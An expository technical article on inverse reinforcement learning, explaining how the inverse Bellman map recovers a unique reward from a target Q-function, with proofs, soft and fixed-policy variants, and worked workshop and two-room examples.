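# Inverse reinforcement learning and the inverse Bellman mapping: recovering a reward function from a target Q-function

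## Rewards, Q-functions and the problem of inferring a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of recovering an agent's reward function from evidence about its behaviour or about how it values its options. The reward function defines the numerical score that the agent acts to accumulate. The problem is the inverse of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a programmer supplies the reward function and an algorithm learns, largely by trial and error, how to collect as much reward as possible. Econometricians study almost the same problem under the name of dynamic discrete choice, where the agents are people choosing jobs or cars and the reward is their utility. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and find that they started independently and arrived at closely related equations.

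The optimal Q-function gives, for each situation and available action, the total future reward an agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible from then on. A reward function determines the optimal Q-function, which in turn determines which actions are best. One line of arithmetic recovers the reward from a Q-function, but behaviour alone leaves much of the reward undetermined.

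### The decision problem

The standard model is the Markov decision process, and a small invented example shows all its parts. A workshop owner has one machine and decides each week what to do with it.

The state s is what the owner needs to know about the present to predict what comes next; here the machine is either good or worn. The action a is what the owner does that week, run the machine or repair it. The reward function R(s,a) is the number the owner receives for taking action a in state s. Running a good machine gives 4, running a worn one gives 0, and a repair gives −3. The transition kernel P(s'|s,a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s'. A good machine that runs for a week has an even chance of becoming worn, a worn machine stays worn until someone repairs it, and a repair always leaves the machine good. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not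 including 1, multiplies a reward t weeks away by γ^t. Here γ = 0.8.

A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action a in each state s. A deterministic policy puts all the probability in each state on one action. The value V(s) is the expected discounted total reward from state s under the best policy. Q(s,a) is the expected discounted total reward from taking action a in state s, even if a is not optimal, and following the best policy afterwards.

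| State | Action | Reward now | Next state | Optimal Q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | Run | 4 | Good or worn, half each | 10 |
| Good | Repair | −3 | Good | 5 |
| Worn | Run | 0 | Worn | 4 |
| Worn | Repair | −3 | Good | 5 |

The value of a state is the larger of its two Q-values, so V(good) = 10 and V(worn) = 5. In the first row, the Q-value of 10 is the immediate reward of 4 plus 0.8 times the average of 10 and 5. In the worn state, running has the higher immediate reward (0 against −3), but repairing has the higher Q-value (5 against 4) because a repaired machine is good the next week.

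The owner's choice also depends on patience. An owner with the same rewards but γ = 0.5 would never repair a worn machine, because repairing it would be worth about −0.33 and leaving it as it is would be worth 0. The two owners behave differently despite having identical rewards, which suggests why it is hard to infer rewards from behaviour.

### Why each reward has exactly one optimal Q-function

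The check on the first row of the table was an instance of the Bellman optimality equation, named after Richard Bellman:

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ E[max over a' of Q(s',a')]

The expectation E is over next states s' drawn from P(s'|s,a). Q appears on both sides, so the equation does not give Q directly, and we have not yet shown that it has exactly one solution.

We can settle this by treating the right-hand side as an operator T, called the Bellman operator, that maps any guess Q to a new function TQ. A solution of the equation is a fixed point of T, a function that T leaves unchanged. Let D be the distance between two guesses Q₁ and Q₂ in the sup norm, which is the largest absolute difference between them over all states and actions. We then apply T to both guesses.

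The rewards are the same on both sides and cancel, leaving γ times the difference between two averages of maxima. If Q₁ and Q₂ never differ by more than D, their maxima in any state also differ by at most D. *Topological Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses this inequality as the key step of its proof. Averaging over next states cannot widen the gap, because an average never exceeds the largest value in it, a point that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states in matrix form. So the new gap is at most γD. An operator that shrinks every distance to at most γ times its original size is called a γ-contraction.

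T has at most one fixed point. If two fixed points were a distance D apart, applying T would leave both unchanged but also bring them within γD of each other, which is possible only if D = 0. A fixed point exists because applying T repeatedly from any starting point produces steps that shrink geometrically, so the sequence converges to a limit, which is the fixed point. This requires the limit to lie inside the space. The economics survey gives the example of repeatedly halving a number in the interval (0, 1], where the map is a contraction but 0, which would be its fixed point, is outside the interval. The space of bounded Q-functions contains all such limits, so each bounded reward function has exactly one optimal Q-function. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents this result as a basis for algorithms such as Q-learning. In the workshop example, applying T twenty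 times to an initial guess of zero everywhere brings every entry within about 0.12 of its value in the table.

Whether the contraction holds depends on the choice of distance. Rawat and Rust state it in the Euclidean norm, where it can fail. Suppose there are two states, both lead to the first, and γ is 0.9. Two guesses about V differ by 1 in the first state and agree in the second. After one round they differ by 0.9 in both states. The largest gap has shrunk from 1 to 0.9, but the Euclidean distance has grown from 1 to about 1.27.

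### Agents that randomise

An ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy, and a small change in the reward either leaves that policy unchanged or makes it switch abruptly to different actions. But people in what looks like the same situation do different things, and a model that predicts one action with certainty assigns probability zero to all the other actions in the data.

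Entropy-regularised control is the usual repair. The entropy of a policy in a state, H = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), is 0 when the agent is certain to take one action and largest when it picks evenly. The agent now earns R(s,a) + λH each period, where the entropy weight λ sets how much randomness is worth. In any one state it faces a small problem: choose probabilities that maximise the average of Q(s,a) plus λH. Setting the derivative with respect to each probability equal to a common constant gives Q(s,a) − λ log π(a|s) = constant, and therefore

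π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/λ) / Σ over b of exp(Q(s,b)/λ)

This is the softmax policy. Putting it back into the objective gives the soft value of the state,

V(s) = λ log Σ over a of exp(Q(s,a)/λ)

which takes the place of the maximum. It is never below the largest Q-value and never more than λ log k above it, where k is the number of actions. As λ falls towards 0 the agent goes back to picking the best action, and as λ grows its choices approach a coin toss.

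When the soft value replaces the maximum, the Bellman equation becomes Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ E[V(s')]. The earlier argument still works, with one new step. Kang (2026) proves this step in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, showing that if two sets of Q-values differ by at most D, so do their soft values. Raising every Q-value by D raises the soft value by D, because every exponential is multiplied by the same factor and the logarithm converts that factor back to D. So the soft problem also has exactly one Q-function for each bounded reward.

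Economists derive the same formulas from a model in which the agent always picks the best action, but each action's payoff includes a random shock that only the agent sees. If the shocks follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the agent's choices appear to the observer to follow a softmax policy. Kang proves that when their scales match, the two models give the same Q-function and the same distribution of observed data, so no amount of such data can distinguish them. Rawat and Rust prefer the model with shocks because they find it unclear why people should care about the entropy of their own policy, but this preference makes no difference to recovering Q from choices.

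What does make a difference is how much a softmax policy gives away. Taking logarithms of the formula for two actions in the same state,

Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) = λ [log π(a|s) − log π(b|s)]

so the choice frequencies reveal by how much one action beats another. A deterministic policy reveals only which one wins. Back in the workshop, the deterministic owner repairs a worn machine at every repair cost from 0 up to about 5.3, and an observer who sees only the repairs cannot say where in that range the cost lies. Give the owner an entropy weight of 1 and the frequencies start to move. With a repair cost of 3, the owner repairs a worn machine 68.8% of the time. With a cost of 5, the figure is about 41%.

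An observer can compute a gap of 0.79 between the two Q-values from the 68.8%. This is a little less than the gap of 1 in the table because the choice is close in the worn state, so the agent can earn the entropy bonus there by acting randomly without losing much return.

The observer has to know λ, since doubling λ and every reward together produces the same frequencies. The calculation also assumes that the owner's choices follow the softmax formula, so if the owner skips repairs out of forgetfulness, the observer will mistake the forgetfulness for a preference.

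### The inverse problem, in two forms

In the first form, we are given a target Q-function and want the reward function that makes it optimal. The target might come from a designer who specifies how good each action should be, or from a learning algorithm that has fitted Q-values to demonstrations. Once Q is fixed, R is the only unknown in the Bellman equation, and solving for it gives the inverse Bellman map, R(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[max over a' of Q(s',a')].

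In the second form, only the agent's behaviour is given, not a Q-function. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), split this problem into a statistical part and a logical one. The statistical part is to estimate the policy π(a|s) and the transition probabilities P(s'|s,a) by counting. If an observer watches for long enough and the agent keeps returning to every state, the share of visits to s on which it takes action a converges to π(a|s), and the share of times that action a in state s leads to s' converges to P(s'|s,a). The logical part is to determine which reward function produced the policy, given perfect knowledge of both. The answer is not unique, most obviously because a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal.

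The second form is older and began in control engineering. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) took a control law as given and asked for all the cost functions under which it is optimal. He answered this only for linear systems with a single control variable, a control law that is a fixed linear function of the measured state, and quadratic costs with constant coefficients. He may not have been the first to ask, since a RAND report, *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, states the problem of finding the criterion functions behind a given optimal policy in much the same terms. Economists took up related questions in the 1970s, among them Thomas Sargent, who used observed labour demand to study wages in 1978.

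Stuart Russell introduced the problem to machine learning in 1998 and noted that it is ill-posed. In 2000, Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterised the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. It gave three algorithms for choosing among them, two for a fully known policy and one for a policy known only through a finite set of observed trajectories. Ng and Russell called the existence of many solutions degeneracy. As a heuristic remedy, they used linear programming to efficiently find the reward that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from other policies. In 2004, Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* applied the idea to learning a task from an expert. Their example was driving, where people can demonstrate what they want far more easily than they can specify how to trade off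 different considerations.

### Why not just copy the behaviour?

Copying the expert is simpler than inferring a reward. A program can learn which action the expert takes in each state by ordinary supervised learning, without assuming that the expert is optimising anything. This may be enough if the program will work in the same environment as the expert.

Knowing the reward helps when the environment changes. Suppose the workshop's spare parts get worse, so that a repair now restores a worn machine only half the time. Someone who had only copied the owner's old policy would keep repairing whenever the machine is worn, which is now worth −1 from the worn state and 6 from the good one. If they knew the rewards, they could solve the new problem and find that the owner should stop repairing, which is worth 0 from the worn state and about 6.7 from the good one.

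Economists call this the Lucas critique. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change when policy changes, so a model fitted to the old rules gives misleading predictions about the new policy. Rawat and Rust give an example from Denmark, which has long taxed new cars very heavily. The tax has varied so little that past data reveal little about what a lower one would do. Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and then simulated alternatives. In the simulations, combining a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on petrol left most citizens better off, raised more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. These are a model's predictions, not the results of a reform, but a record of past purchases alone could not have produced them. Rawat and Rust allow that simpler models of behaviour can also make some such forecasts where policy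 has varied enough in the past.

Sometimes the goal is to learn the reward itself. Rawat and Rust describe work on Google Maps that used 110 million trips to infer how travellers weigh traffic and distance against things like hills and scenery. The work improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24%. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish learning what a person wants from imitating them. A reward that has little to do with the demonstrator's intentions can still be used for imitation if it helps the program imitate, but it is useless for learning what the person wants.

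A reward that merely fits the observed policy may be no better for prediction than a copy of that policy. For example, a reward of 1 for running a good machine, 1 for repairing a worn one and 0 for anything else explains every observation of the deterministic workshop owner. But it makes the same policy optimal under any transition kernel, so it predicts that the owner will keep repairing worn machines even when the spare parts get worse, as a copy would. Cao and colleagues conclude that valid predictions in a changed environment may require the specific reward the agent faces, not just one that fits the observed policy.

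## Computing the reward from a target Q-function

Only one reward is consistent with a given Q-function, although many rewards can be consistent with the same policy. The inverse Bellman map therefore recovers the owner's original rewards from the workshop's Q-values.

That example had to succeed because its Q-values came from a reward. The outcome is less obvious for a Q-function that someone writes down without deriving it from a reward.

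### Two rooms

Suppose an agent is in one of two rooms. In each period it can stay or move to the other room. Both actions always succeed, and the discount factor is γ = 0.9. A designer picks four target values more or less at random: Q(1,stay) = 5, Q(1,move) = 8, Q(2,stay) = 10 and Q(2,move) = 6.

The best target value is 8 in room 1 and 10 in room 2. From each target value, the inverse Bellman map subtracts the discounted value of the room where the agent will be next:

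R(1,stay) = 5 − 0.9 × 8 = −2.2

R(1,move) = 8 − 0.9 × 10 = −1

R(2,stay) = 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1

R(2,move) = 6 − 0.9 × 8 = −1.2

We can check this by solving the decision problem with these four rewards, without using the target. Staying in room 2 forever gives a reward of 1 each period, for a total value of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. This is optimal because no action gives a reward above 1. From room 1, the best choice is to move at once, which has value −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. Waiting one period first has value −2.2 + 0.9 × 8 = 5. Leaving room 2 and coming back has value −1.2 + 0.9 × 8 = 6. All four values match the target.

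Computing Q from R by iteration takes more work than the four subtractions that gave R from Q. If the algorithm starts from zero everywhere and applies the Bellman operator repeatedly, then from the second round on every entry is below its target by exactly 10 × 0.9^n, where n is the number of rounds. After 50 rounds the error is still about 0.05. The forward calculation has to account for all future rewards, while the inverse looks only one step ahead because the target Q-values already include the later rewards.

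### The theorem and its proof

The general result is as follows. For γ below 1, a known transition kernel P and any bounded target Q, exactly one reward function R(s,a) has Q as its optimal Q-function, and it is

R(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[max over a' of Q(s',a')]

Bounded means that some fixed number exceeds every |Q(s,a)|, which is automatic when there are finitely many states and actions.

The proof has two halves. The first shows that no other reward can work. If Q is the optimal Q-function of some reward R, then Q and R satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, and rearranging it gives the formula above. Everything on the formula's right-hand side is known, so any two rewards with the same optimal Q-function are equal. This half uses only rearrangement and holds for any γ.

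The formula always produces a candidate reward R, and the target Q satisfies the Bellman equation for R by construction. The optimal Q-function for R also satisfies this equation. If the equation had two solutions, Q might be the other one, a function that satisfies the equation without being the expected return of any policy. In that case, no reward would have Q as its optimal Q-function.

The candidate reward is bounded, since its absolute value is at most (1 + γ) times the bound on Q. The Bellman operator for this reward is therefore a γ-contraction and has a single fixed point. The target and the optimal Q-function are both fixed points, so they are equal.

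Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, uses essentially this argument as one step in proving that a tiny change in rewards can flip an agent's behaviour. Tracing how a change in the reward affects the best action is awkward, so Xu chooses the Q-functions first and computes the rewards from them. In the rooms, raising Q(1,stay) from 5 to 8 makes staying and moving tie in room 1. The map gives R(1,stay) = 0.8 and leaves the other rewards unchanged. Raising Q(1,stay) again, to 8.01, makes staying the only best action in room 1. R(1,stay) becomes 0.801, and R(2,move) goes from −1.2 to −1.209. An agent that had been breaking the tie by moving has to switch to staying, although no reward has changed by as much as 0.01.

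### Following the reward through time

We can also see why the formula works by adding up rewards along a trajectory. Write V(s) for the largest target value in state s and A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s) for the advantage of an action, which is zero for a best action and negative for any other. Each reward is a target value minus the discounted value of the next state, so when we add up n periods, neighbouring terms pair off. The expected discounted reward over those n periods is the expectation of

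Q(s₀,a₀) + [γ A(s₁,a₁) + … + γ^(n−1) A(sₙ₋₁,aₙ₋₁)] − γ^n V(sₙ)

The bracket is zero if the agent takes a best action at every step after the first, and negative otherwise. The last term vanishes as n grows, because V is bounded and γ^n goes to 0. So an agent that always picks the action with the highest target value after the first step collects exactly Q(s₀,a₀), and no agent collects more. This proves the existence half a second time, without using the contraction.

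It also gives the loss in return from each mistake. An agent that moves from room 1 to room 2, comes straight back and then acts optimally makes one mistake, the move back. That move has an advantage of 6 − 10 = −4 and happens one period in, so the agent's return should be 8 − 0.9 × 4 = 4.4. Adding the discounted rewards directly gives −1 + 0.9 × (−1.2) + 0.81 × 8, which is also 4.4.

When the last term, −γ^n V(sₙ), does not vanish, the target can satisfy the Bellman equation without being the optimal Q-function.

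### What the answer depends on

A table of Q-values determines a unique reward only once P and γ are fixed. With γ = 0.5, the same four targets give rewards of 1, 3, 5 and 2, in the order used above. If γ stays at 0.9 but the door sticks, so that a move fails half the time, the rewards for moving become −0.1 in room 1 and −2.1 in room 2.

How many rewards change when one target Q-value changes depends on whether that value belongs to a best action. Lowering Q(1,stay) from 5 to 4 changes only R(1,stay), which also falls by 1, because staying is not the best action in room 1 and so does not affect V(1). Raising Q(1,move) from 8 to 9 raises R(1,move) by 1, but it also raises V(1), so the rewards for the two actions that end in room 1, staying there and moving in from room 2, each fall by 0.9.

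The target Q-function only has to be bounded. A designer can fill in the table without checking that the entries are consistent with one another, because the reward is computed to fit them. This works because R can take a separate value for every state and action. If the reward could depend only on the state, no reward would produce most targets. The two-room target would be impossible, for example, because it requires a reward of −2.2 for staying in room 1 and −1 for leaving it.

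Some papers use "optimal" more loosely than the theorem does. *Lagrangian Method for Q-Function Learning (with Applications to Machine Translation)* (2022) calls a Q-function optimal if it leads to optimal behaviour, so one problem has many optimal Q-functions, including any that rank the actions in the right order. In the theorem, Q(s,a) must be the actual expected return. For a designer who cares only about the ranking, different rewards can work equally well. For example, changing Q(1,stay) from 5 to 7 keeps the same ranking but changes the reward from −2.2 to −0.2.

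### When the policy is fixed

Sometimes a Q-function describes how one particular policy π performs, rather than the best possible performance. Q^π(s,a) is then the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. The maximum in the Bellman equation becomes an average over π's own choices. Let P^π be the matrix that takes this average:

(P^π Q)(s,a) = Σ over s' of P(s'|s,a) Σ over a' of π(a'|s') Q(s',a')

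The reward is now R = Q − γP^π Q, or (I − γP^π)Q, where I is the identity matrix.

Unlike the inverse Bellman map, this map is linear. With the policy fixed, negating every target value negates every reward. This does not hold for the inverse Bellman map because it uses a maximum over actions. For example, negating the two-room target gives R(1,stay) = −5 + 0.9 × 5 = −0.5, whereas a linear map would give 2.2.

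Linearity makes the way back from R to Q explicit. It is the Neumann series, the matrix version of 1/(1 − x) = 1 + x + x² + …:

Q = R + γP^π R + γ²(P^π)² R + …

Multiplying the first n terms by I − γP^π leaves only R and a remainder, γ^n (P^π)^n R. The remainder vanishes as n grows because γ^n shrinks and P^π only takes averages, which can't enlarge the largest entry. The term γ^k (P^π)^k R is the expected discounted reward k periods ahead, so the series is the definition of Q^π written in matrix form.

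For a fixed policy, rewards and Q-functions therefore correspond one to one. Hejna and Sadigh (2023) prove this in *Inverse Preference Learning* and use it to learn from people's comparisons of pairs of behaviours. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the same correspondence for an observed expert's policy.

Take an agent that tosses a fair coin in each room. Its average target value is 6.5 in room 1 and 8 in room 2, and the fixed-policy map gives

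R(1,stay) = 5 − 0.9 × 6.5 = −0.85

R(1,move) = 8 − 0.9 × 8 = 0.8

R(2,stay) = 10 − 0.9 × 8 = 2.8

R(2,move) = 6 − 0.9 × 6.5 = 0.15

With these rewards, the coin-tosser's Q-values are exactly the four targets. The fixed-policy map guarantees this match, but it does not make π optimal, and here tossing a coin is far from optimal. Staying in room 2 forever is worth 2.8/0.1 = 28, and moving there from room 1 and then staying is worth 26, while tossing a coin is worth 8 from room 2 and 6.5 from room 1. The optimal Q-values for this reward are 22.55, 26, 28 and 23.55, far from the targets.

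*On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* treats π as optimal only if, in each state, every action it uses has a Q-value equal to π's average there and every action it avoids has a Q-value no higher. The coin-tosser fails this test because in room 1 it uses actions worth 5 and 8, which average 6.5. If a policy passes, its average equals the maximum in every state, so the fixed-policy map gives the same reward as the inverse Bellman map. Otherwise, the fixed-policy rewards are at least as high everywhere, because the map subtracts an average, which never exceeds the maximum. For the coin-tosser, they are higher by 1.35 for actions that lead to room 1 and by 1.8 for actions that lead to room 2.

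Hejna and Sadigh warn that the policy behind a fixed-policy Q-function could be extremely suboptimal, and they switch to a map for the optimal policy. However, their convergence proof skips a step. It cites the fixed-policy result for the optimal map too, but that result doesn't apply because the best policy changes with Q, which makes the map nonlinear. The conclusion is still right, and the contraction argument supplies the missing step, at least for finitely many states and actions.

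### When the agent also earns a bonus for randomness

An entropy-regularised agent needs its own version of both maps. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, a paper on learning by imitation, work these out for finitely many states and actions and λ = 1. For a fixed policy they define

V^π(s) = Σ over a of π(a|s) [Q(s,a) − log π(a|s)]

which is the policy's average Q-value plus its entropy. Their inverse soft Bellman operator takes Q to the reward Q(s,a) − γ E[V^π(s')]. Lemma 3.2 of the paper is that, for any fixed π, this operator is a bijection: every reward comes from exactly one Q, and that Q is the only one satisfying π's soft Bellman equation for the reward.

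The proof is a small extension of the linear case. In vector form the operator is R = Q − γP^π(Q − log π). Subtracting log π from both sides gives

R − log π = (I − γP^π)(Q − log π)

The matrix is the same as before, so the Neumann series inverts it, and adding log π back gives Q.

The proof as written works only if π gives every action some probability, since log 0 is infinite. We can avoid this by putting the entropy in a separate term, R = (I − γP^π)Q − γ E[H(s')], where H(s') is the entropy of π in the next state. For a fixed policy, the bonus therefore only shifts the rewards by an amount that doesn't depend on Q. For the coin-tosser, the entropy is log 2, about 0.693, in both rooms, so all four of its rewards drop by 0.9 × 0.693, or about 0.62.

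For an agent that behaves optimally, the soft value replaces the maximum:

R(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[λ log Σ over a' of exp(Q(s',a')/λ)]

Both halves of the earlier proof carry over. Rearranging the soft Bellman equation shows that only one reward satisfies it for a given Q, and since the soft operator is also a γ-contraction, Q is the only soft-optimal Q-function for that reward. Garg and colleagues prove that this map is also a bijection, and that the softmax policy built from Q is optimal for the recovered reward. This policy is computed from Q, so it doesn't have to be guessed. Under it, Q(s,a) − log π(a|s) is the same for every action in a state and equals the soft value. V^π is therefore the soft value, and the fixed-policy map for the softmax policy gives the same reward as the soft-optimal map.

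With λ = 1, the soft value is 8 + log(1 + e^(−3)), or about 8.049, in room 1 and about 10.018 in room 2. Each is slightly above the room's maximum Q-value, so the rewards are slightly lower.

| Room and action | Target Q | Optimal agent | Soft-optimal agent, λ = 1 | Coin-tosser, no bonus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, stay | 5 | −2.2 | −2.244 | −0.85 |
| 1, move | 8 | −1 | −1.016 | 0.8 |
| 2, stay | 10 | 1 | 0.984 | 2.8 |
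| 2, move | 6 | −1.2 | −1.244 | 0.15 |

The optimal reward minus the soft-optimal reward equals γ times the expected gap between the soft value and the maximum Q-value in the next state. As noted earlier, that gap lies between 0 and λ log|A|, where |A| is the number of actions. The soft-optimal reward is therefore at most γλ log|A| below the optimal reward, and never above it.

In the rooms the limit is about 0.62, but the actual differences are only 0.044 and 0.016 because the two actions in each room have well-separated values. For two actions whose values are Δ apart, the difference before discounting is λ log(1 + exp(−Δ/λ)), and Δ is 3 in room 1 and 4 in room 2. The difference reaches the limit when all the actions in the next state have the same value.

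With a large λ, such as λ = 10, the same targets give rewards of about −7.19, −5.62, −3.62 and −6.19. Every reward is negative even though every target value is positive, because the entropy bonuses exceed the total return. Computing a reward from a Q-function therefore requires knowing which kind of agent the Q-function describes.

### Without discounting

Adding a constant c to every target Q-value adds (1 − γ)c to every reward. In the rooms example, where γ = 0.9, adding 10 to each Q-value adds 1 to each reward. The effect shrinks as γ approaches 1. At γ = 1, Q and Q + c give the same reward, so c cannot be recovered from the reward. The same is true of the soft version, because the soft value also rises by c.

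With γ = 1, the map gives rewards of −3, −2, 0 and −2 in the rooms example. The best plan is still to go to room 2 and stay there, where the reward is now 0 per period. The true totals are −5, −2, 0 and −4, each 10 below its target, so the target satisfies the Bellman equation but isn't the optimal Q-function. The difference comes from −V(sₙ), the last term in the sum along a trajectory. Without discounting, this term does not shrink as n grows, so an agent that ends up in room 2 has V(2) = 10 subtracted from its total.

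At γ = 1, the rearranging half of the proof still holds, but the contraction half fails. In the rooms example, the reward then determines Q except for a single additive constant. If the door were locked, each room could have its own constant.

The correspondence also fails in the other direction, because some rewards have no Q-function at γ = 1. For example, a reward of 1 for every period in room 2 adds up to infinity. The inverse map cannot produce such a reward from a bounded target, because an agent that follows the target's best actions has an expected total reward over n periods of V(s₀) minus the expected V(sₙ). This total stays bounded as n grows, so the average reward per period goes to zero.

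A discount factor just below 1 is a simple workaround, but it changes the problem. *Lagrangian Method for Q-Function Learning (with Applications to Machine Translation)* points out that the fixed point under a uniform discount is in general not optimal for the undiscounted total, even in the weaker sense of ranking actions correctly. It instead uses a discount that varies from state to state. A discount that equals 1 during an episode and 0 once the episode is over keeps the total undiscounted. This discount also restores a unique fixed point if there are finitely many states and every episode is certain to end whatever the agent does.

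### A fixed number of periods

A known end date removes the difficulty altogether. Suppose the agent acts T times and nothing after that counts. The target is now a separate function Q_t for each period t, and

R_t(s,a) = Q_t(s,a) − γ E[max over a' of Q_{t+1}(s',a')]

with no future term in the last period, so that the final reward simply equals the final target. We can check the solution by working backwards. The last Q-function is the last reward, the one before it follows from those two, and so on to the start. No contraction is needed, and the argument works at γ = 1. The free constant has gone too, because adding c to every target in every period leaves the earlier rewards alone but raises the last one by c.

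With a finite horizon, the recovered reward usually depends on the period, even when the target does not. For example, if the two-room agent has three periods, no discounting and the same four targets in each period, the rewards are −3, −2, 0 and −2 in the first two periods and 5, 8, 10 and 6 in the third, so only the last period has positive rewards. Most targets have no solution if the reward has to be the same in every period.

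Text generation avoids the dependence on dates. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) treats a language model as an agent whose state is the text so far and whose action is to append a token (a word or piece of a word), until an end marker stops the process. Because the text only grows, no state can occur twice. The state therefore already contains the date, so a reward that changes over time is a reward that depends on the state.

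Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, rewards and soft-optimal Q-functions correspond one to one in this setting without discounting. They note that earlier results by Garg and colleagues and by Hejna and Sadigh required γ < 1. Their version includes a penalty for deviating from a reference model, which adds a known term to each reward but leaves the argument unchanged. The argument relies on the terminal state having a value of zero.

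### Infinite and continuous spaces

The theorem's proof also works for infinitely many states, but the bound on Q now has to be an explicit assumption. Suppose the states are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the only action moves the agent from state n to state n + 1. Let the target be Q(n) = γ^(−n), which grows without limit. The inverse Bellman map gives a reward of γ^(−n) − γ × γ^(−(n+1)) = 0 in every state. The optimal Q-function for zero reward is zero, so the map fails to recover a reward for which the target is optimal, even with γ below 1. The cause is again the last term in the trajectory sum, which does not vanish because V grows exactly as fast as γ^n shrinks, keeping their product at 1.

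For a fixed policy and bounded functions, the correspondence extends easily to infinite state spaces. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) uses it on a general state space with finitely many actions. *SequenceMatch* (Cundy and Ermon, 2023) extends the soft fixed-policy result of Garg and colleagues to the state space of all finite token sequences, with a backspace action that deletes the last token.

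When the actions are continuous, a bounded Q may have no maximum in a state. For example, if the actions are the numbers strictly between 0 and 1 and Q(s,a) = a, every action has a better one above it. The formula still works if the maximum is replaced with the least upper bound, but no action attains that bound, so no optimal policy exists. The least upper bound may also be too irregular a function of the state to average over.

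Xu's assumptions remove both problems. The state and action spaces are compact, which for sets of real numbers means that they are bounded and include their endpoints. Q is continuous, and small changes in the state or action change the distribution of next states only slightly. The maximum is then always attained, the recovered reward is continuous, and the theorem pairs continuous rewards with continuous Q-functions. When the states are continuous but there are finitely many actions, as in Kang's version of the soft problem, Q only needs to be bounded and regular enough for its averages to be defined.

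With continuous actions, the soft reward also loses its simple relation to the ordinary one, because the sum inside the soft value becomes an integral. If the actions are the numbers from 0 to 1, that integral is the average of exp(Q/λ), which can't exceed the largest value of exp(Q/λ). The soft value is then at or below the maximum of Q, so the soft reward is at or above the ordinary reward, the reverse of the order with finitely many actions. The difference between the two rewards also has no general bound like γλ log|A|. For example, if Q(s',a) = −100a and λ = 1, the maximum is 0 and the soft value is about −4.6, and a steeper slope lowers it further.

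## When the form of the reward is restricted

The inverse Bellman map returns a reward with a separate value for every state and action, but many papers use a different class of rewards. Ng and Russell made the reward a function of the state alone. Cao and colleagues let it depend on the state and the action, and Skalse and Abate let it depend on the next state as well. The choice matters even when we know the target Q-function completely, because a narrower class may contain no reward for which the target is optimal and a wider class may contain many.

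### Rewards that depend only on the state

Suppose the agent receives R(s) for being in state s, whatever it does there. The Bellman equation is then Q(s,a) = R(s) + γ E[V(s')], where V(s') is the largest target value in the next state. We know everything here except R(s), so we can compute

Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s')]

for each action. A state-only reward exists exactly when, in every state, this number is the same for all actions, and the common value is R(s). The expression is just the inverse Bellman map, so either the one reward it returns ignores the action or no state-only reward will do.

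The |A| numbers in each state must be equal, which gives |A| − 1 equations per state and |S|(|A| − 1) in total. With 100 states and 10 actions, the 1,000 target values must satisfy 900 equations. A target chosen without these equations in mind will almost certainly fail the test.

The two-room target fails because the two actions in each room have different rewards. These are −2.2 and −1 in room 1, and 1 and −1.2 in room 2. Suppose we raise Q(1,stay) from 5 to 6.2 and Q(2,move) from 6 to 8.2, and keep Q(1,move) at 8 and Q(2,stay) at 10. Both actions in room 1 now have a reward of −1 (6.2 − 7.2 and 8 − 9), and both actions in room 2 have a reward of 1 (10 − 9 and 8.2 − 7.2). The new target passes, with R(1) = −1 and R(2) = 1.

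Those two replacement values were the only ones that would work. Subtracting the Bellman equations for two actions a and b in the same state removes the reward and leaves

Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) = γ (E[V(s')|s,a] − E[V(s')|s,b])

so one action can beat another only by leading somewhere better. Room 2 is worth 2 more than room 1, so an action that leads to room 2 has to beat one that leads to room 1 by exactly 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, in both rooms. The original gaps were 3 and 4. Two actions with the same next-state probabilities must have equal Q-values.

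A designer who wants a state-only reward can choose the best value V(s) in each state freely, compute R(s) = V(s) − γ max over a of E[V(s')], and then compute the Q-values. This gives the designer |S| free numbers, as the count of equations implies. Choosing 8 and 10 gives the passing target above. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves that different rewards have different optimal value functions, which can hold in general only for state-only rewards. If the reward may depend on the action, V does not determine it. For example, the original and repaired targets have the same best values, 8 and 10, but different rewards.

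For an entropy-regularised agent, the soft value replaces V in the test. When we know only the agent's policy, we don't know V, so Cao and colleagues test whether some choice of V would make the reward independent of the action.

A modeller can sometimes avoid the restriction by adding states. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) note in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that a task with a more general reward has an equivalent version with extra states and a simpler reward. They warn that this may not help in inferring a reward, because the data may not cover the extra states. In that case, assuming a simpler reward is a substantive claim about the agent.

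### Rewards that depend on the next state

If the reward can also depend on where the agent ends up, a solution always exists, because we can take the R(s,a) from the inverse Bellman map and ignore the next state. But it is rarely the only solution. The Bellman equation now constrains only the average reward over next states:

E[R(s,a,s')] = Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s')]

If the rooms keep the original four targets but the door sticks on half of all attempts to move, the average reward for trying to leave room 1 is still −0.1. Any pair of rewards for success and failure with that average is consistent with the targets.

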